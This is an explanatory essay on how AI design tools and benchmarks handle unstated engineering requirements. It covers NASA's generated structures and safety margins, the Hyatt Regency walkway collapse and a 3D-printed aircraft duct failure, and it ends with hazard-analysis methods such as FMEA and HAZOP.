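Sun and Sha argue that the last two columns are too strict for functional requests, because many different edits could meet the same goal. That is fair, but overlap can also overstate the model's performance. Many edits change only one number or one feature, so a part returned unchanged would often overlap heavily with the target.

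For functional requests, they therefore added a judge, the small vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. It scored each edit from 1 to 5 using the instruction and pictures of the part before and after the edit. It gave 82% of the edits a 5 and 14% a 4. The reported average of 4.375 cannot be right, since those shares imply an average of at least 4.70.

### The hollowed part

In one of Sun and Sha's examples, the request was to make a part lighter. The model cut a disc-shaped hollow inside the solid and left the outside unchanged. Sun and Sha present this as a success. The part does weigh less, but whether it still works depends on facts the request left out.

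Suppose the part is a wide aluminium plate 20 mm thick, and the edit removes the middle 10 mm. This leaves a 5 mm skin on each side, and the weight falls by almost half. If the side walls hold the skins firmly together, the plate loses only

(10 ÷ 20)³ = 1/8

of its bending stiffness, because material near the middle does little to resist bending. For a plate that only has to resist bending, this is an excellent edit.

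But suppose a pump is mounted on the plate with M8 screws in threaded holes 16 mm deep. The upper skin now holds only 5 mm of thread, or four turns. A common rule for aluminium is at least 12 mm, so the screws could tear out. If an oil passage runs through the plate, the hollow may cut into it and cause a leak. A milling cutter also can't reach a fully enclosed hollow, and a metal-powder 3D printer would leave it full of powder.

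The evaluation checked none of this. The judge was given no information about loads, material or mounting, and no simulation results. It couldn't even have detected a fully enclosed hollow, because the pictures before and after the edit would look the same.

The judge did catch some visible failures. The model once responded to a request to improve manufacturability by adding a groove that made the surface more complex. When asked to add holes to a plate, it centred one on the plate's edge and cut a semicircle.

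*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested edits more strictly, measuring each edited part to check that it had the requested change and kept the specified features. The eight models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, passed on 59–72% of the edits. When the models built parts from scratch, 58% of the valid solids broke at least one stated requirement or manufacturing rule.

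Those rules define "manufacturability" in terms a program can check. Walls must be at least 1 mm thick and holes at least 2 mm wide, and no hole may be deeper than eight times its diameter. Singh and colleagues describe them as general screens that do not certify a part for manufacture. A similar list for the hollowed part would include the load it carries, the thread its screws need and the passages it must keep sealed.

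### Grading by simulation

Simulation can test a design's behaviour without comparing its shape to a reference. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a benchmark that uses this approach for 101 tasks in nine engineering domains. For each task, the model submits design values or code, and a script runs them through a suitable simulator, such as finite element analysis for a structure. A design passes only if it meets every requirement, but it can earn partial credit. Every task has a reference design that passes, so none is impossible.

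Guo and colleagues tested twelve models three times on each task. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall pass rate, at 34%. The table shows pass rates by domain.

| Domain | Tasks | o3 | Best model in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 63% | 69% |
| Structure design | 13 | 31% | 50% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 21% | 47% |
| Signal processing | 18 | 41% | 41% |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 40% | 40% |
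| Operating systems | 8 | 25% | 38% |
| Control | 18 | 35% | 36% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 24% | 29% |
| Analog circuits | 5 | 0% | 0% |

All twelve models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the rates describe a past generation of models. The mechanical figures also rest on only seven tasks, with three attempts at each, so o3's 24% means five passes in 21 attempts.

Guo and colleagues labelled the errors of three models by hand. Missing domain knowledge and broken constraints made up 55–67% of the errors, while arithmetic accounted for at most 9%. Another 10–19% came from applying a memorised or textbook solution without adapting it to the task.

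On a subset of 71 tasks, o3's pass rate rose substantially, to almost 60%, when it could revise its design up to ten times using the scores and simulation logs. However, those logs would never show a forgotten load.

EngDesign also provides little evidence about unstated requirements because its makers worked to remove them. A language model checked whether each task description contained enough information, and contributors filled any gaps it found. EngDesign therefore tests whether a model can meet stated functional requirements, but leaves out the step of working out what those requirements are.

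The newest scores on the benchmark seem to be in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026). On 92 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 51.9 points out of 100 when it answered directly and 65.4 with software that let it monitor a running simulation and step in when something went wrong. In structural engineering, the average rose only from 41.8 to 46.0. These averages include partial credit, so they don't show how far pass rates have risen since 2025.

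No EngDesign results for late-2026 models appear to be public, but a similar test on optical devices includes one of these models. In *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two came within 5% of every performance target. Splitting light into channels on a chip is very different from designing a bracket, so the pass rate doesn't apply to bracket design. However, Dong and colleagues found a similar gap between valid and working designs in MUSE.

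### How much models know about ordinary use

There is still good reason for optimism, because textbooks, catalogues and repair manuals describe what thousands of parts are for, and language models are trained on many of them. A model given the words "park bench" doesn't have to infer from the shape that people will sit on it.

The most direct evidence comes from *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 5.5 short descriptions of 50 objects. From each description, the agent wrote down how people use the object, where it is held, what loads act on it and how large those loads are. It then generated a shape, chose materials and ran a structural analysis. For a park bench, it applied loads to the seat and backrest and fixed the four feet. It held an electric toothbrush at the grip and pressed on the brush head. For a hammer, it chose steel for the head and wood for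 the handle. On average, each object took 6.5 minutes and cost $1.30.

These are sensible choices that nobody had specified, but the grades were more mixed. Two panels of language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, reviewed every analysis. Both panels gave a high grade to the supports and loads for 24 of the 50 objects, and to the materials for 19. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about as well, with 26 and 18, which suggests that this kind of knowledge doesn't require the largest models. Materials for soft parts caused the most trouble.

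The grades are only a rough guide, because the panels agreed little more often than by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.19–0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement) and no engineers took part. The test also favours conventional knowledge. Most people could describe how a bench is used, but a custom bracket may have a purpose that only its designer knows. Even for the bench, the agent's load case covers someone sitting down but not someone standing on the backrest.

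Conventional knowledge can mislead as well. Many engineering texts describe split lock washers as a way to stop nuts from loosening, so a model trained on them may recommend one where it won't work. The memorised solutions that Guo and colleagues found are errors of this kind. AgenticTO's agent did something similar when it added unrequested bosses to the television bracket.

Designing a mechanism that performs a function is harder than naming the function. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, tested this design task on 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, winches and alarm clocks. A clamp, for example, had to close, hold an object and release it, but the request didn't specify the mechanism. Each design then had to pass a simulated test of the whole sequence, adapted to how that design worked. Before the test, an alarm clock driven by a falling weight needs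 its weight raised, while one driven by a spring needs winding.

At least one of four recent models succeeded on 34 of the 46 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, but it solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks. All four models did worst where parts had to engage, grip, slide or release, as a lock washer must.

Much of the success came from the tests. GPT-6 Astra solved eight tasks when it had to devise its own tests, and 22 when it had tests built from the required functions, along with detailed reports on each failure. The model could evidently fix many of its designs once a simulation showed what was wrong. It also set up the final tests for every system compared, so an independent evaluator might have reached somewhat different totals.

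The simulation treats the parts as rigid bodies. It can show that a clamp closes, holds and lets go, but it can't detect whether the arms are too thin for the force of the grip.

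## Safety margins in NASA's generated structures

Engineers check whether a clamp's arms are thick enough by comparing the stress in them with the stress the material can take. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has applied this check to dozens of parts generated by software. Ryan McClelland, the research engineer who leads the work, calls the parts "evolved structures". He mostly uses the generative design feature of Autodesk's Fusion, which runs a topology optimization and turns the result into an editable CAD model. A workshop then mills or prints the part directly from that model.

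### One bracket from bolt holes to test

In *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (2022), McClelland describes a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. The bracket holds a 1.35 kg mirror assembly on the back of the telescope, with four bolts on the mirror side and three on the telescope side. It must stay clear of the mirror and the light path, and it must survive loads of 10 times gravity vertically and 3 times gravity sideways when the parachute opens. Its lowest natural frequency must exceed 100 hertz so that the telescope's cooler doesn't set it vibrating. The target mass is 0.2 kg.

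McClelland entered the metal around the bolt holes as regions to keep, and the bolts, mirror and light path as regions to avoid. The software then looked for the stiffest 0.2 kg aluminium shape that a mill or a 3D printer could make. For comparison, a senior engineer designed the bracket by hand in four versions, with McClelland doing the stress analysis. His 2023 slides, also titled *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2023), give the results:

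| Design | Mass (kg) | Lowest frequency (Hz) | Highest stress (MPa) | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, version 1 | 0.59 | 137 | 26.3 | Milling |
| By hand, version 2 | 0.18 | 37 | 189 | Hard to mill, no quote |
| By hand, version 3 | 0.27 | 65 | 103 | Hard to mill, no quote |
| By hand, version 4 | 0.18 | 108 | 60.7 | Not possible |
| Generated for milling | 0.20 | 147 | 14.8 | $1,000, 3 days |
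| Generated for printing | 0.20 | 177 | 11.2 | $2,000, 3 weeks |

McClelland reports that the generated brackets have seven to nine times less stress than the human design. The human design in that comparison is version 3, which was too heavy, missed the frequency requirement and was hard to make. The milled bracket has 44% less stress and weighs 66% less than version 1, the only hand design that was ready to machine. His other main claim, a threefold gain in frequency per kilogram, holds against both versions. These are large improvements, although they come from one designer's work on one bracket.

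Two engineers took two days to produce the hand designs, while one engineer produced the generated ones in about 30 minutes, plus an hour of computing. Checking takes additional time, but according to the programme's manual, McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, an experienced user can design and validate a simple part whose requirements are known in as little as a day.

In vibration tests, the lowest frequencies of three brackets were within 3% of the predictions. The strength predictions were much less accurate. In load tests, the brackets generally failed at more than three times the predicted load, probably because the prediction relied on the highest stress at a single point. The milled bracket was also stronger than the printed ones, although it was predicted to be weaker. McClelland suggests that the data sheets for the printed metals were less reliable.

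### Limit load, ultimate load and margin

NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines the limit load as the greatest load, or combination of loads, that a structure may experience in service under all expected conditions. Engineers multiply the limit load by factors of safety to get design loads, usually two. The part must not deform permanently and harmfully at the yield design load, and must not break or collapse at the higher ultimate design load.

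The margin of safety is the strength left over after applying the factor:

margin = strength ÷ (factor × limit stress) − 1

Suppose an aluminium part yields at 276 MPa, the yield factor is 1.25 and the stress at limit load is 120 MPa. The margin is

276 ÷ (1.25 × 120) − 1 = 0.84,

so the load could rise by 84% before the part failed the requirement. A margin of zero is a pass, and a negative one is a failure.

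The margin also depends on which strength value is used. The 276 MPa is a typical value for 6061-T6, a common aluminium alloy, but the guaranteed minimum for plate is about 240 MPa, which lowers the margin to 0.60. McClelland's guide tells engineers to take strengths for machined parts from MMPDS, the standard aerospace handbook of metal properties.

### What "design for 10 kN" leaves out

A brief that asks for an aluminium tie bar and adds only "design for 10 kN" doesn't specify which load it means. If 10 kN is the limit load, the bar must not yield at 12.5 kN, so it needs a cross-section of 12,500 ÷ 276 = 45.3 mm². A tool can get this wrong in either direction:

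| What the tool does | Cross-section (mm²) | Yield margin |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the factor once | 45.3 | 0 |
| Allows 276 MPa at limit load | 36.2 | −0.20 |
| Applies the factor twice | 56.6 | 0.25 |

An optimizer can easily make the mistake in the second row, because materials tables list 276 MPa as the strength. The third row's mistake happens when an engineer enters 12.5 kN, which already includes the factor, and the tool multiplies by 1.25 again. The bar is safe but 25% heavier than necessary.

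The tool might also take 10 kN as the ultimate design load. For an alloy that breaks at 310 MPa, it would then give the bar a cross-section of about 32 mm². If the engineer meant the limit load, that bar would be about to break at a load it may well meet in service.

"Factor of safety" is also ambiguous. Many CAD programs use it to mean the strength divided by the calculated stress, instead of a chosen multiplier. For the part stressed to 120 MPa, that result would be 2.3. McClelland's guide suggests initially setting Fusion's safety factor between 2.0 and 3.0, partly to cover NASA's factors and partly because the optimizer's coarse mesh can underestimate stress. If Fusion measures against yield, a part that just reaches 2.0 has a NASA margin of 2.0 ÷ 1.25 − 1 = 0.6.

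The stress used to calculate the margin also depends on a convention. In one of the guide's examples, the calculated stress peaks at 232.5 MPa on the edge of a bolt hole, where the model represents the bolt as perfectly rigid. The guide describes this peak as unrealistic and uses the stress one mesh element away, 83 MPa. With a yield strength of 276 MPa and a factor of 1.25, the margin is −0.05 at the peak and 1.66 one element away. Ignoring the peak is reasonable because real bolts and the metal around them deform slightly. But one element is a shorter distance in a finer mesh, so two careful analysts could report different margins for the same part.

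### Where the factors come from

NASA bases its factors on experience, not on a calculated probability of failure. They depend on the material and on how engineers will test the part. The standard's minimum values include:

| Material and test | Yield factor | Ultimate factor |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, tested on a separate copy | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Metal, tested on the flight part itself | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| Beryllium | 1.4 | 1.6 |
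| Composite at joints and changes of thickness, safety-critical | None | 2.0 |
| Unpressurised glass on robotic missions, tested | None | 3.0 |
| Unpressurised glass on robotic missions, analysis only | None | 5.0 |
| Load-bearing fabric, where failure could cost a life or the vehicle | None | 4.0 |

The two rows for metal show why the test matters. Engineers can load a separate copy to 1.4 times the limit load and scrap it afterwards. If they test the part that will fly, they load it to only 1.2 times the limit load. That part must survive undamaged, so its yield factor is slightly higher, at 1.25. A design tool can't work out the test plan from the shape or the loads. The guide's usual factors of 1.25 and 1.4 suit a metal part that engineers will test and then fly, but they would be wrong for a glass part.

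NASA sometimes lets engineers skip the strength test on a metal part. They generally have to use larger safety factors, but that alone doesn't justify skipping the test. One acceptable justification is that the structure is simple, its load paths are easy to work out, and the engineers are confident about every significant load. A generated part with a dozen curving branches would rarely qualify on those grounds.

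All these factors apply only if the limit loads are "well defined", and the standard does not cover how to work out those loads. The European equivalent, ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* (2019), also assumes that engineers have used recognised methods to find the limit loads, including their scatter. Neither standard presents its factors as protection against loads that engineers failed to list.

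### Strength that nobody asked for

The surplus metal in a hand-designed part can give some of that protection by accident. It is often there because the engineer picked the next standard plate thickness up, or kept an arm the same depth throughout to make machining easier.

Suppose an aluminium arm is 100 mm long, 10 mm wide and 20 mm deep, and carries 800 newtons at its free end. The stress where it meets the wall is 120 MPa, so the margin there is the 0.84 calculated earlier. The stress falls towards the free end, so most of the metal carries little stress. An optimizer that minimizes mass would taper the arm until the stress was 120 MPa along its whole length. The tapered arm is a third lighter and has the same calculated margin.

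Suppose that, before anyone attaches the load, a technician levers on the free end, applying a moment of 20 newton-metres. This causes a stress of 30 MPa in the straight arm. The tapered arm is only 6.3 mm deep at a point 10 mm from the end, so the stress there is 300 MPa and the arm bends permanently. The margin of 0.84 was correct for both arms, but it applied only to the 800-newton load.

According to the guide, Fusion's "Minimize Mass" setting removes material until the part reaches the safety factor or another limit. The guide generally recommends maximizing stiffness at a chosen mass instead, as McClelland did for the EXCITE bracket. That bracket's yield margin is about 14, based on a strength of 276 MPa. Almost all of this surplus is a by-product of making the bracket stiff, so an optimized part can be much stronger than requested if something other than strength determines its size.

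The guide also describes cases where leaving out metal caused problems. In one part, the software left four bolt pads separate, which gave the best stiffness for the mass, but the pads deflected under the milling cutter. Joining them would have added metal that the flight loads didn't require. The software may also leave a mount unconnected to the rest of the part when another mount carries more than ten times its load.

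### What people still check

McClelland says on NASA's web page *Generative Design* that "the algorithms do need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin. In his guide, he tells engineers to adjust the target mass until the design "looks good". He also recommends adding spare threaded holes, because the people assembling an instrument often need to attach a cable or a thermal blanket that nobody planned for.

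It helps for people to be suspicious of thin members, partly because the optimizer's calculations are weak there. According to the guide, a member needs two or three mesh cells through its thickness for accurate results, so engineers must repeat the stress analysis on a finer mesh before manufacture. For flight parts, specialists do a more extensive analysis that includes vibration. Inspectors then measure at least the position and size of every structural member, mainly to catch gross errors such as a part made from the wrong file.

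Engineers' intuition is a limited safeguard. McClelland attributes it in his slides to "a lifetime of training", but most engineers trained on plates, ribs and beams, and he describes the generated parts as weird and alien. An engineer may reject a sound member because it looks odd, or accept a weak one because everything around it looks odd too.

### The argument that margins become clearer

McClelland argues that generated parts are no riskier than human-designed ones and may be safer. The engineer has to enter every load, keep-out zone and bolt clearance explicitly, so anyone can review the list. The same person can define the problem and check the result, which removes handovers between designer, analyst and machinist where mistakes can occur. According to the slides, human designs are also no more robust against unplanned loads.

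The EXCITE bracket partly supports this. Version 2 of the hand design had a yield margin of only 0.17 because the designer cut pockets in it to save weight. Accidental strength is also unreliable, because nobody has calculated how much there is and it may be in the wrong place. An engineer can't know whether the arm is thick enough to withstand the technician's push without adding that push as a load case.

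But explicit load cases make a margin better known only for the loads they list. The tapered arm is a counterexample to the claim that hand-made and optimized parts are equally vulnerable to unlisted loads, at least when strength determines the size. McClelland's tests show only that the parts survived the required loads, so they don't settle the question. A fair test would apply the same unplanned loads to a generated part and a hand-designed part that had both passed the same requirements.

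The biggest weight savings also seem to come partly from combining parts. create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength* reports that an optical bench, the base that holds an instrument's optical parts, went from 3.6 kg to about 600 grams. The new version replaced about ten parts with one, so some of the savings presumably came from eliminating joints and bolts, not just surplus metal.

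### From written requirements to a stress report

Goddard has since extended the process so that it can start from ordinary language. Holmes's *Text-to-spaceship* describes how an engineer can type or speak to an AI model, which writes a structured input file. Another program turns the file into a CAD model, a finite element model and a stress report. The team is using Synera, a tool that links engineering programs, to help turn McClelland's guide into code. The abstract of a June 2026 seminar, NASA's *Text-to-Spaceship* (2026), describes plans to scale this up into a secure, cloud-based set of design, analysis and manufacturing tools that AI can operate.

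Turning the guide into code means automating its "smart defaults", which project requirements can override. Many are harmless, such as leaving three bolt diameters of metal across each bolt hole, but the default loads need more care. When a project hasn't supplied any loads, the guide estimates them from the supported mass plus 20% for the new part. For the EXCITE mirror, that mass is 1.62 kg, and the guide's table gives a launch load of about 65 times gravity in every direction.

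That is 6.5 times the vertical load in the EXCITE requirements and more than 20 times the sideways load, because a balloon is much gentler than a rocket. If the request didn't mention the balloon, the tool could design for a rocket launch and make the bracket heavier than necessary. Using balloon loads for a part that flies on a rocket would be dangerous, and a safety factor of 1.4 would be far too small to cover the difference. NASA's standard for calculating loads, revised in March 2026, wouldn't supply the balloon figure either. Vibrationdata's *NASA-STD-5002B* notes that the standard excludes balloons.

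The structured file at least gives an engineer one place to check which load the tool assumed. McClelland told Holmes that the process had been applied more than 60 times, and that each new application helps reveal complications the team hadn't thought of. The guide grew out of that experience. There seem to be no published figures on how often the text-to-structure tool chooses the wrong load, or on how many of those applications had to be corrected for something the original requirements left out.

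## Two accidents involving redesigned parts

In 1981, two walkways fell in a Kansas City hotel after a steel company changed how they hung from the roof. In 2025, a light aircraft lost power on its approach to an English airport because heat had softened a 3D-printed air duct. The walkways predate AI design tools, and the official report on the aircraft gives no sign that anyone used AI to design the duct. But investigators traced the engineering in both cases in enough detail to show which requirement went missing and where.

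### The record on AI-generated parts

No official investigation seems to have attributed a physical failure to an AI-generated part. This is weak evidence that such parts are safe, because many of the tools are new and investigators don't always establish how a part was designed. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report on the aircraft (AAIB, 2026) doesn't name the duct's designer or the software. Jones (2025), in *Roundtable*, summarises a June 2025 discussion in which structural engineers treated AI's safety risks as potential.

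*A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors* (Kiers, 2026) describes the closest case, an obstacle course that Kiers built in a back garden for a child's birthday in May 2023, using steel pipes about 2.1 m tall. At one point ChatGPT gave 43 pounds (190 N) as the sideways pull at the top that would bend a pipe. With a perfectly rigid base, the force would be 620–860 N, depending on the steel, but Kiers considers 190 N plausible for a pole in soil with someone swinging from it.

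Kiers objected that 43 pounds seemed far too low. ChatGPT then switched to the formula for a column buckling under a vertical load, which gave 3,203 pounds (14,200 N). Kiers accepted that figure, and the poles bent almost immediately.

Kiers had also asked about the "breaking point", meaning the load at which the poles would stop working. ChatGPT gave the load that would snap the steel, which is much higher than the load that would bend it permanently. Kiers had not mentioned in the question that the poles had to stay straight. A current model would probably avoid the wrong formula, but it could still correctly calculate the breaking load when the user needs the load that causes permanent bending. The story is Kiers's own account, and it is only loosely comparable to a case in which an AI tool generates a part, because ChatGPT only sized the poles.

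Failures involving ordinary engineering software are easier to find. IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a concrete slab that cracked because it had less than half the reinforcement it needed. Nobody had checked the computer model or done a basic hand calculation. CROSS (2026), a report from the same voluntary reporting scheme, describes an analysis program that had the wrong properties for a steel section. An AI agent that used the program would use the same wrong values.

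### One rod becomes two

The Hyatt Regency in Kansas City had three walkways suspended across its lobby, with the fourth-floor walkway directly above the second-floor one. The National Bureau of Standards investigated the collapse. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) explains that the approved drawings hung the second- and fourth-floor walkways from the same six steel rods. Each rod ran down from the roof through a hollow steel beam under the upper walkway and another under the lower one, with a nut and washer beneath each beam to hold it up.

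During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod ended at the fourth-floor beam. The lower rod hung from the same beam, 102 mm from the upper rod, and held up the second-floor walkway.

Let *P* be the load that one walkway puts on one rod. With a continuous rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam supports only the fourth-floor walkway, so the load on that connection is

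N = P.

The second-floor walkway's load enters the rod lower down and never passes through the fourth-floor beam. With two rods, the lower one pulls down on the fourth-floor beam with a force *P*. The upper nut has to support this as well as the fourth-floor walkway:

N = P + P = 2P.

The top of the upper rod carries 2*P* in both arrangements, which makes the change easy to misjudge. If two people hang from a rope and each grips it, each holds only their own weight. If the lower person instead hangs from the upper person's ankles, the rope carries the same total, but the upper person's hands must hold twice as much.

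Marshall and colleagues put *P* at about 90 kN. On the drawings, a typical span weighed 73 kN and had to support 107 kN of people, and each rod carried half the total. They estimated the connections' strength by testing copies of them and pieces of the wreckage. The building code's factor of safety was at least 1.67.

| Fourth-floor connection | One rod, as approved | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
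| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Strength expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Estimated strength | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Share of the expected strength | 60% | 27% |

By NASA's formula, the margin of safety was −0.40 for the approved design and −0.73 for the one the builders installed. Both margins are negative, so the approved connection was already inadequate, and the rod change made it much worse.

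On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, the most heavily loaded connection carried at most 95 kN, roughly half its design load. The walkways' own weight accounted for 84 kN of this, and the connection's estimated strength was 81 kN, so it had almost no strength to spare for people. Once any connection failed, its neighbours could not carry the extra load. The two walkways fell into a crowded lobby, killing 113 people by the Bureau's count and 114 by a later court's, and injuring at least 186.

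The approved design would have held that evening, because no connection would have carried more than about 51 kN. The third-floor walkway, which had its own rods, stayed up with only 53% of the strength the code required. A year of ordinary use had not exposed the fault in any of the three walkways.

### How the change got through

*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), the appeal ruling on the engineers' licences, describes how the approval happened. The fabricator proposed the two-rod arrangement because of problems making the original. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, testified that he had expected the fabricator to design the connections. The fabricator believed that Duncan had already designed the connections shown in his drawings. Duncan's preliminary sketches included information about the loads on the connections, but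 the final drawings left it out.

A technician at Duncan's firm asked about the change, and Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". This was true of the load in the rods but not of the load on the nut under the fourth-floor beam. An architect also asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was. According to Marshall and colleagues, the fabricator's drawings carried review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect.

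The engineers had another chance to find the error when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid them to recheck the whole atrium. They reported that the walkways were satisfactory, though they had checked only the roof steel. The Missouri licensing board later revoked the licences of Duncan, his supervisor and their firm, and the appeal court upheld the board's decision.

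The lost requirement was that the fourth-floor connection must carry 2*P* with the code's factor of safety. Nobody had written it in that form, but the project documents contained the facts behind it. The general notes specified a load of 4.8 kPa from people in corridors and lobby areas, and Marshall and colleagues took these areas to include the walkways. The drawings gave the sizes and materials needed to work out the walkways' weight. An engineer could have found the doubled load by sketching the forces on one beam, and could also have found the original design's weakness by comparing that load with the connection's strength. The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of connections like this one.

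### A printed elbow for a light aircraft

The Cozy Mk IV is a four-seat aircraft that owners build from plans. On 18 March 2025, one was approaching Gloucestershire Airport, where the pilot intended to abandon the landing and climb away. At about 500 feet, the pilot opened the throttle and found that the engine had no power. The aircraft cleared a road and a line of bushes, came down short of the runway and hit an antenna array. The pilot had minor injuries, but the aircraft was a write-off.

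Investigators found that a printed plastic elbow carrying air to the engine had softened and collapsed, cutting off most of the airflow. The aircraft's plans show an elbow made from four layers of glass cloth in epoxy resin, with a short length of thin aluminium tube at the inlet end, where the air filter clamps on. The AAIB explains that the tube supports that end of the elbow at any temperature. The printed replacement had the same shape but lacked the tube, one of the features that would have kept it open when hot.

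A previous owner had bought the printed elbow at an American airshow and fitted it while changing the fuel system. The vendor had apparently said it was made of ABS plastic with carbon fibre and had a glass transition temperature of 105°C. This is the temperature at which a hard plastic becomes soft and flexible. The figure for the epoxy in the plans was 84°C, so the owner reasoned that the printed part would tolerate more heat than the original.

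After the accident, laboratory tests on two samples from the elbow gave 52.8°C and 54.0°C, about 50 degrees below the claimed figure and 30 below the epoxy's. The AAIB didn't identify the exact material. It suggests that extending the airbrake under the aircraft's belly may have drawn hot air from around the exhaust pipes over the elbow, which was already absorbing heat from the engine. If so, the elbow was hottest during the approach, when the pilot had little height left to deal with a loss of power.

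The owner's comparison would have been incomplete even if the vendor's figure had been right. It covered the two materials but left out the aluminium tube. It also used the epoxy's softening point in place of the temperature the part would reach. The accident report doesn't give that temperature either.

The Light Aircraft Association (LAA), which assesses modifications to such aircraft, approved the new fuel system in 2022 without knowing about the elbow, which wasn't on the parts list in the owner's application. The system had run for 37 hours when the engine lost power. The LAA now plans to alert all its inspectors to the risks of 3D-printed parts.

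The elbow had to keep its shape at the temperatures and suction under the engine cowling. The plans described a construction that provided some protection, but the application didn't mention the replacement. Listing the elbow would at least have given the LAA's engineers a chance to question the material and the missing tube. The owner could also have tested the part in an oven at 84°C, the epoxy's limit. That is 30 degrees above the plastic's actual transition temperature, so the part would very likely have softened.

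### What a tool would have known in 2026

If the Kansas City fabricator had asked a text-to-CAD tool to replace each long rod with two short ones, the tool could have fully met the request, which is about geometry. Every solid would have been valid, every part would have touched the next, and the design would have passed a checklist based on the request.

A structural agent would have done better only if someone had given it information about more than the beam. If the engineer had entered the fourth-floor walkway's load but forgotten the pull from the lower rod, AgenticTO's rules would have found no contradiction, and its certificate doesn't cover strength. But a program with a model of both walkways, their weights and the 4.8 kPa load could calculate 2*P* by elementary statics, without guessing what the designer intended.

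A list of connections, like the one *ASSEMCAD* writes, would also make the change visible. Both beams attach to the same rod in the approved design, but in the revised one the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam. No one seems to have published a test of whether current agents detect such a change and recalculate the loads. The Hyatt accident would make a poor test, because many textbooks describe it and a model might simply recognise it.

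Asking the designer might not have helped. The technician and the architect both asked Duncan about the new arrangement, and he reassured them. He would presumably have given a clarifying agent the same answer. A tool should calculate any value it can from facts it already has, even if the designer seems sure.

Whether a tool would have kept the elbow's aluminium tube depends on what the owner supplied. The full plans would have shown the tube, but a request for a part printed in one piece might have led the tool to leave it out. A photograph of a finished elbow might have shown no evidence of the tube. A shape score would not have reflected the change of material, and the loss of such a thin tube would hardly have affected it.

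A language model might well infer that a duct beside an engine gets hot, since this is common knowledge, and ask how hot, but the owner may not have known. If the model had asked about the plastic instead, the owner would probably have passed on the vendor's figure of 105°C. A check for implausible values would have accepted that figure because it is ordinary for ABS.

An AI reviewer at the LAA would have received the same incomplete parts list as the human engineers. It might have asked how air reached the new fuel controller, but it could also have assumed that the original elbow was still in place. Even if the list had included the printed elbow, the reviewer would have needed two temperatures that nobody had measured, one from a sensor under the cowling and the other from a sample of the plastic.

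## Verification rules for safety-critical designs and design tools

The engineers at the Light Aircraft Association could assess only what the owner had listed, and the list didn't include the printed elbow. Anyone who checks an AI tool's design against the brief has the same problem, because verification compares a design with written requirements and can't reveal a missing one.

Repeatedly checking a design against its brief doesn't reveal what the brief leaves out. Suppose a tool designs 1,000 brackets and gets 50 wrong. Forty contradict the brief, for instance by having a hole in the wrong place. The other 10 fail to account for a load that the brief also omits. A reviewer who catches 90% of the contradictions misses 4 of the 40. A second, equally good reviewer working independently reduces that to about 0.4 on average. But all 10 brackets with a missing load pass both reviews. AgenticTO's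 fixed rules similarly caught nearly every contradiction but few changes to the intended problem.

This is a good argument against relying on verification alone, but safety-critical industries also use methods that look for conditions nobody has listed.

### Looking for missing requirements

A design brief might specify that a car's brake-pedal bracket must withstand 500 newtons at the pedal, perhaps because that is the most force test drivers may apply under UN Regulation 13-H, which covers passenger-car brakes. A frightened driver can push much harder. Formula Student, a competition in which university teams build racing cars, requires the pedal and its mounting to withstand 2,000 newtons.

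In a design review, engineers from other departments question a design before the company approves it. A brake-test engineer may know how hard people push in an emergency, and a service engineer may know that mechanics brace a foot against the brake pedal. The outcome depends on who attends and what they ask. In Kansas City, the architect asked whether the two-rod arrangement was sound and got a reassuring answer, but a request to see the forces on the beam would have been harder to dismiss.

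Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is more systematic. A team lists each function of a part, the ways the part could fail to perform it, and the effects and possible causes of each failure. The pedal bracket has to hold the pedal's pivot still. If the pivot moves, the pedal may reach the floor before the brakes fully apply. The team then has to think of causes that aren't in the brief, such as a hard push in an emergency, a weld that cracks after years of use, or rust from wet shoes.

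Teams traditionally score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. The product can rank a fatal failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) below a minor fault (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). A 2019 handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the product with tables that give severity more weight. With both methods, the scores only set the order in which teams address failures, and teams find the missing requirements in the list of causes.

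Hazard analysis starts from the harm, here a car that doesn't slow down, and looks for ways it could happen. A related method from the chemical industry, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applies guide words to each quantity in a system. For the force on the pedal, "more" could mean an emergency stop, "reverse" a shoe caught underneath, and "other than" a sideways kick. As with OntoAgent's checklist, nobody has to notice a gap in the brief before using the method. A language model could work through such a list in seconds, though an engineer would still have to judge which possibilities matter.

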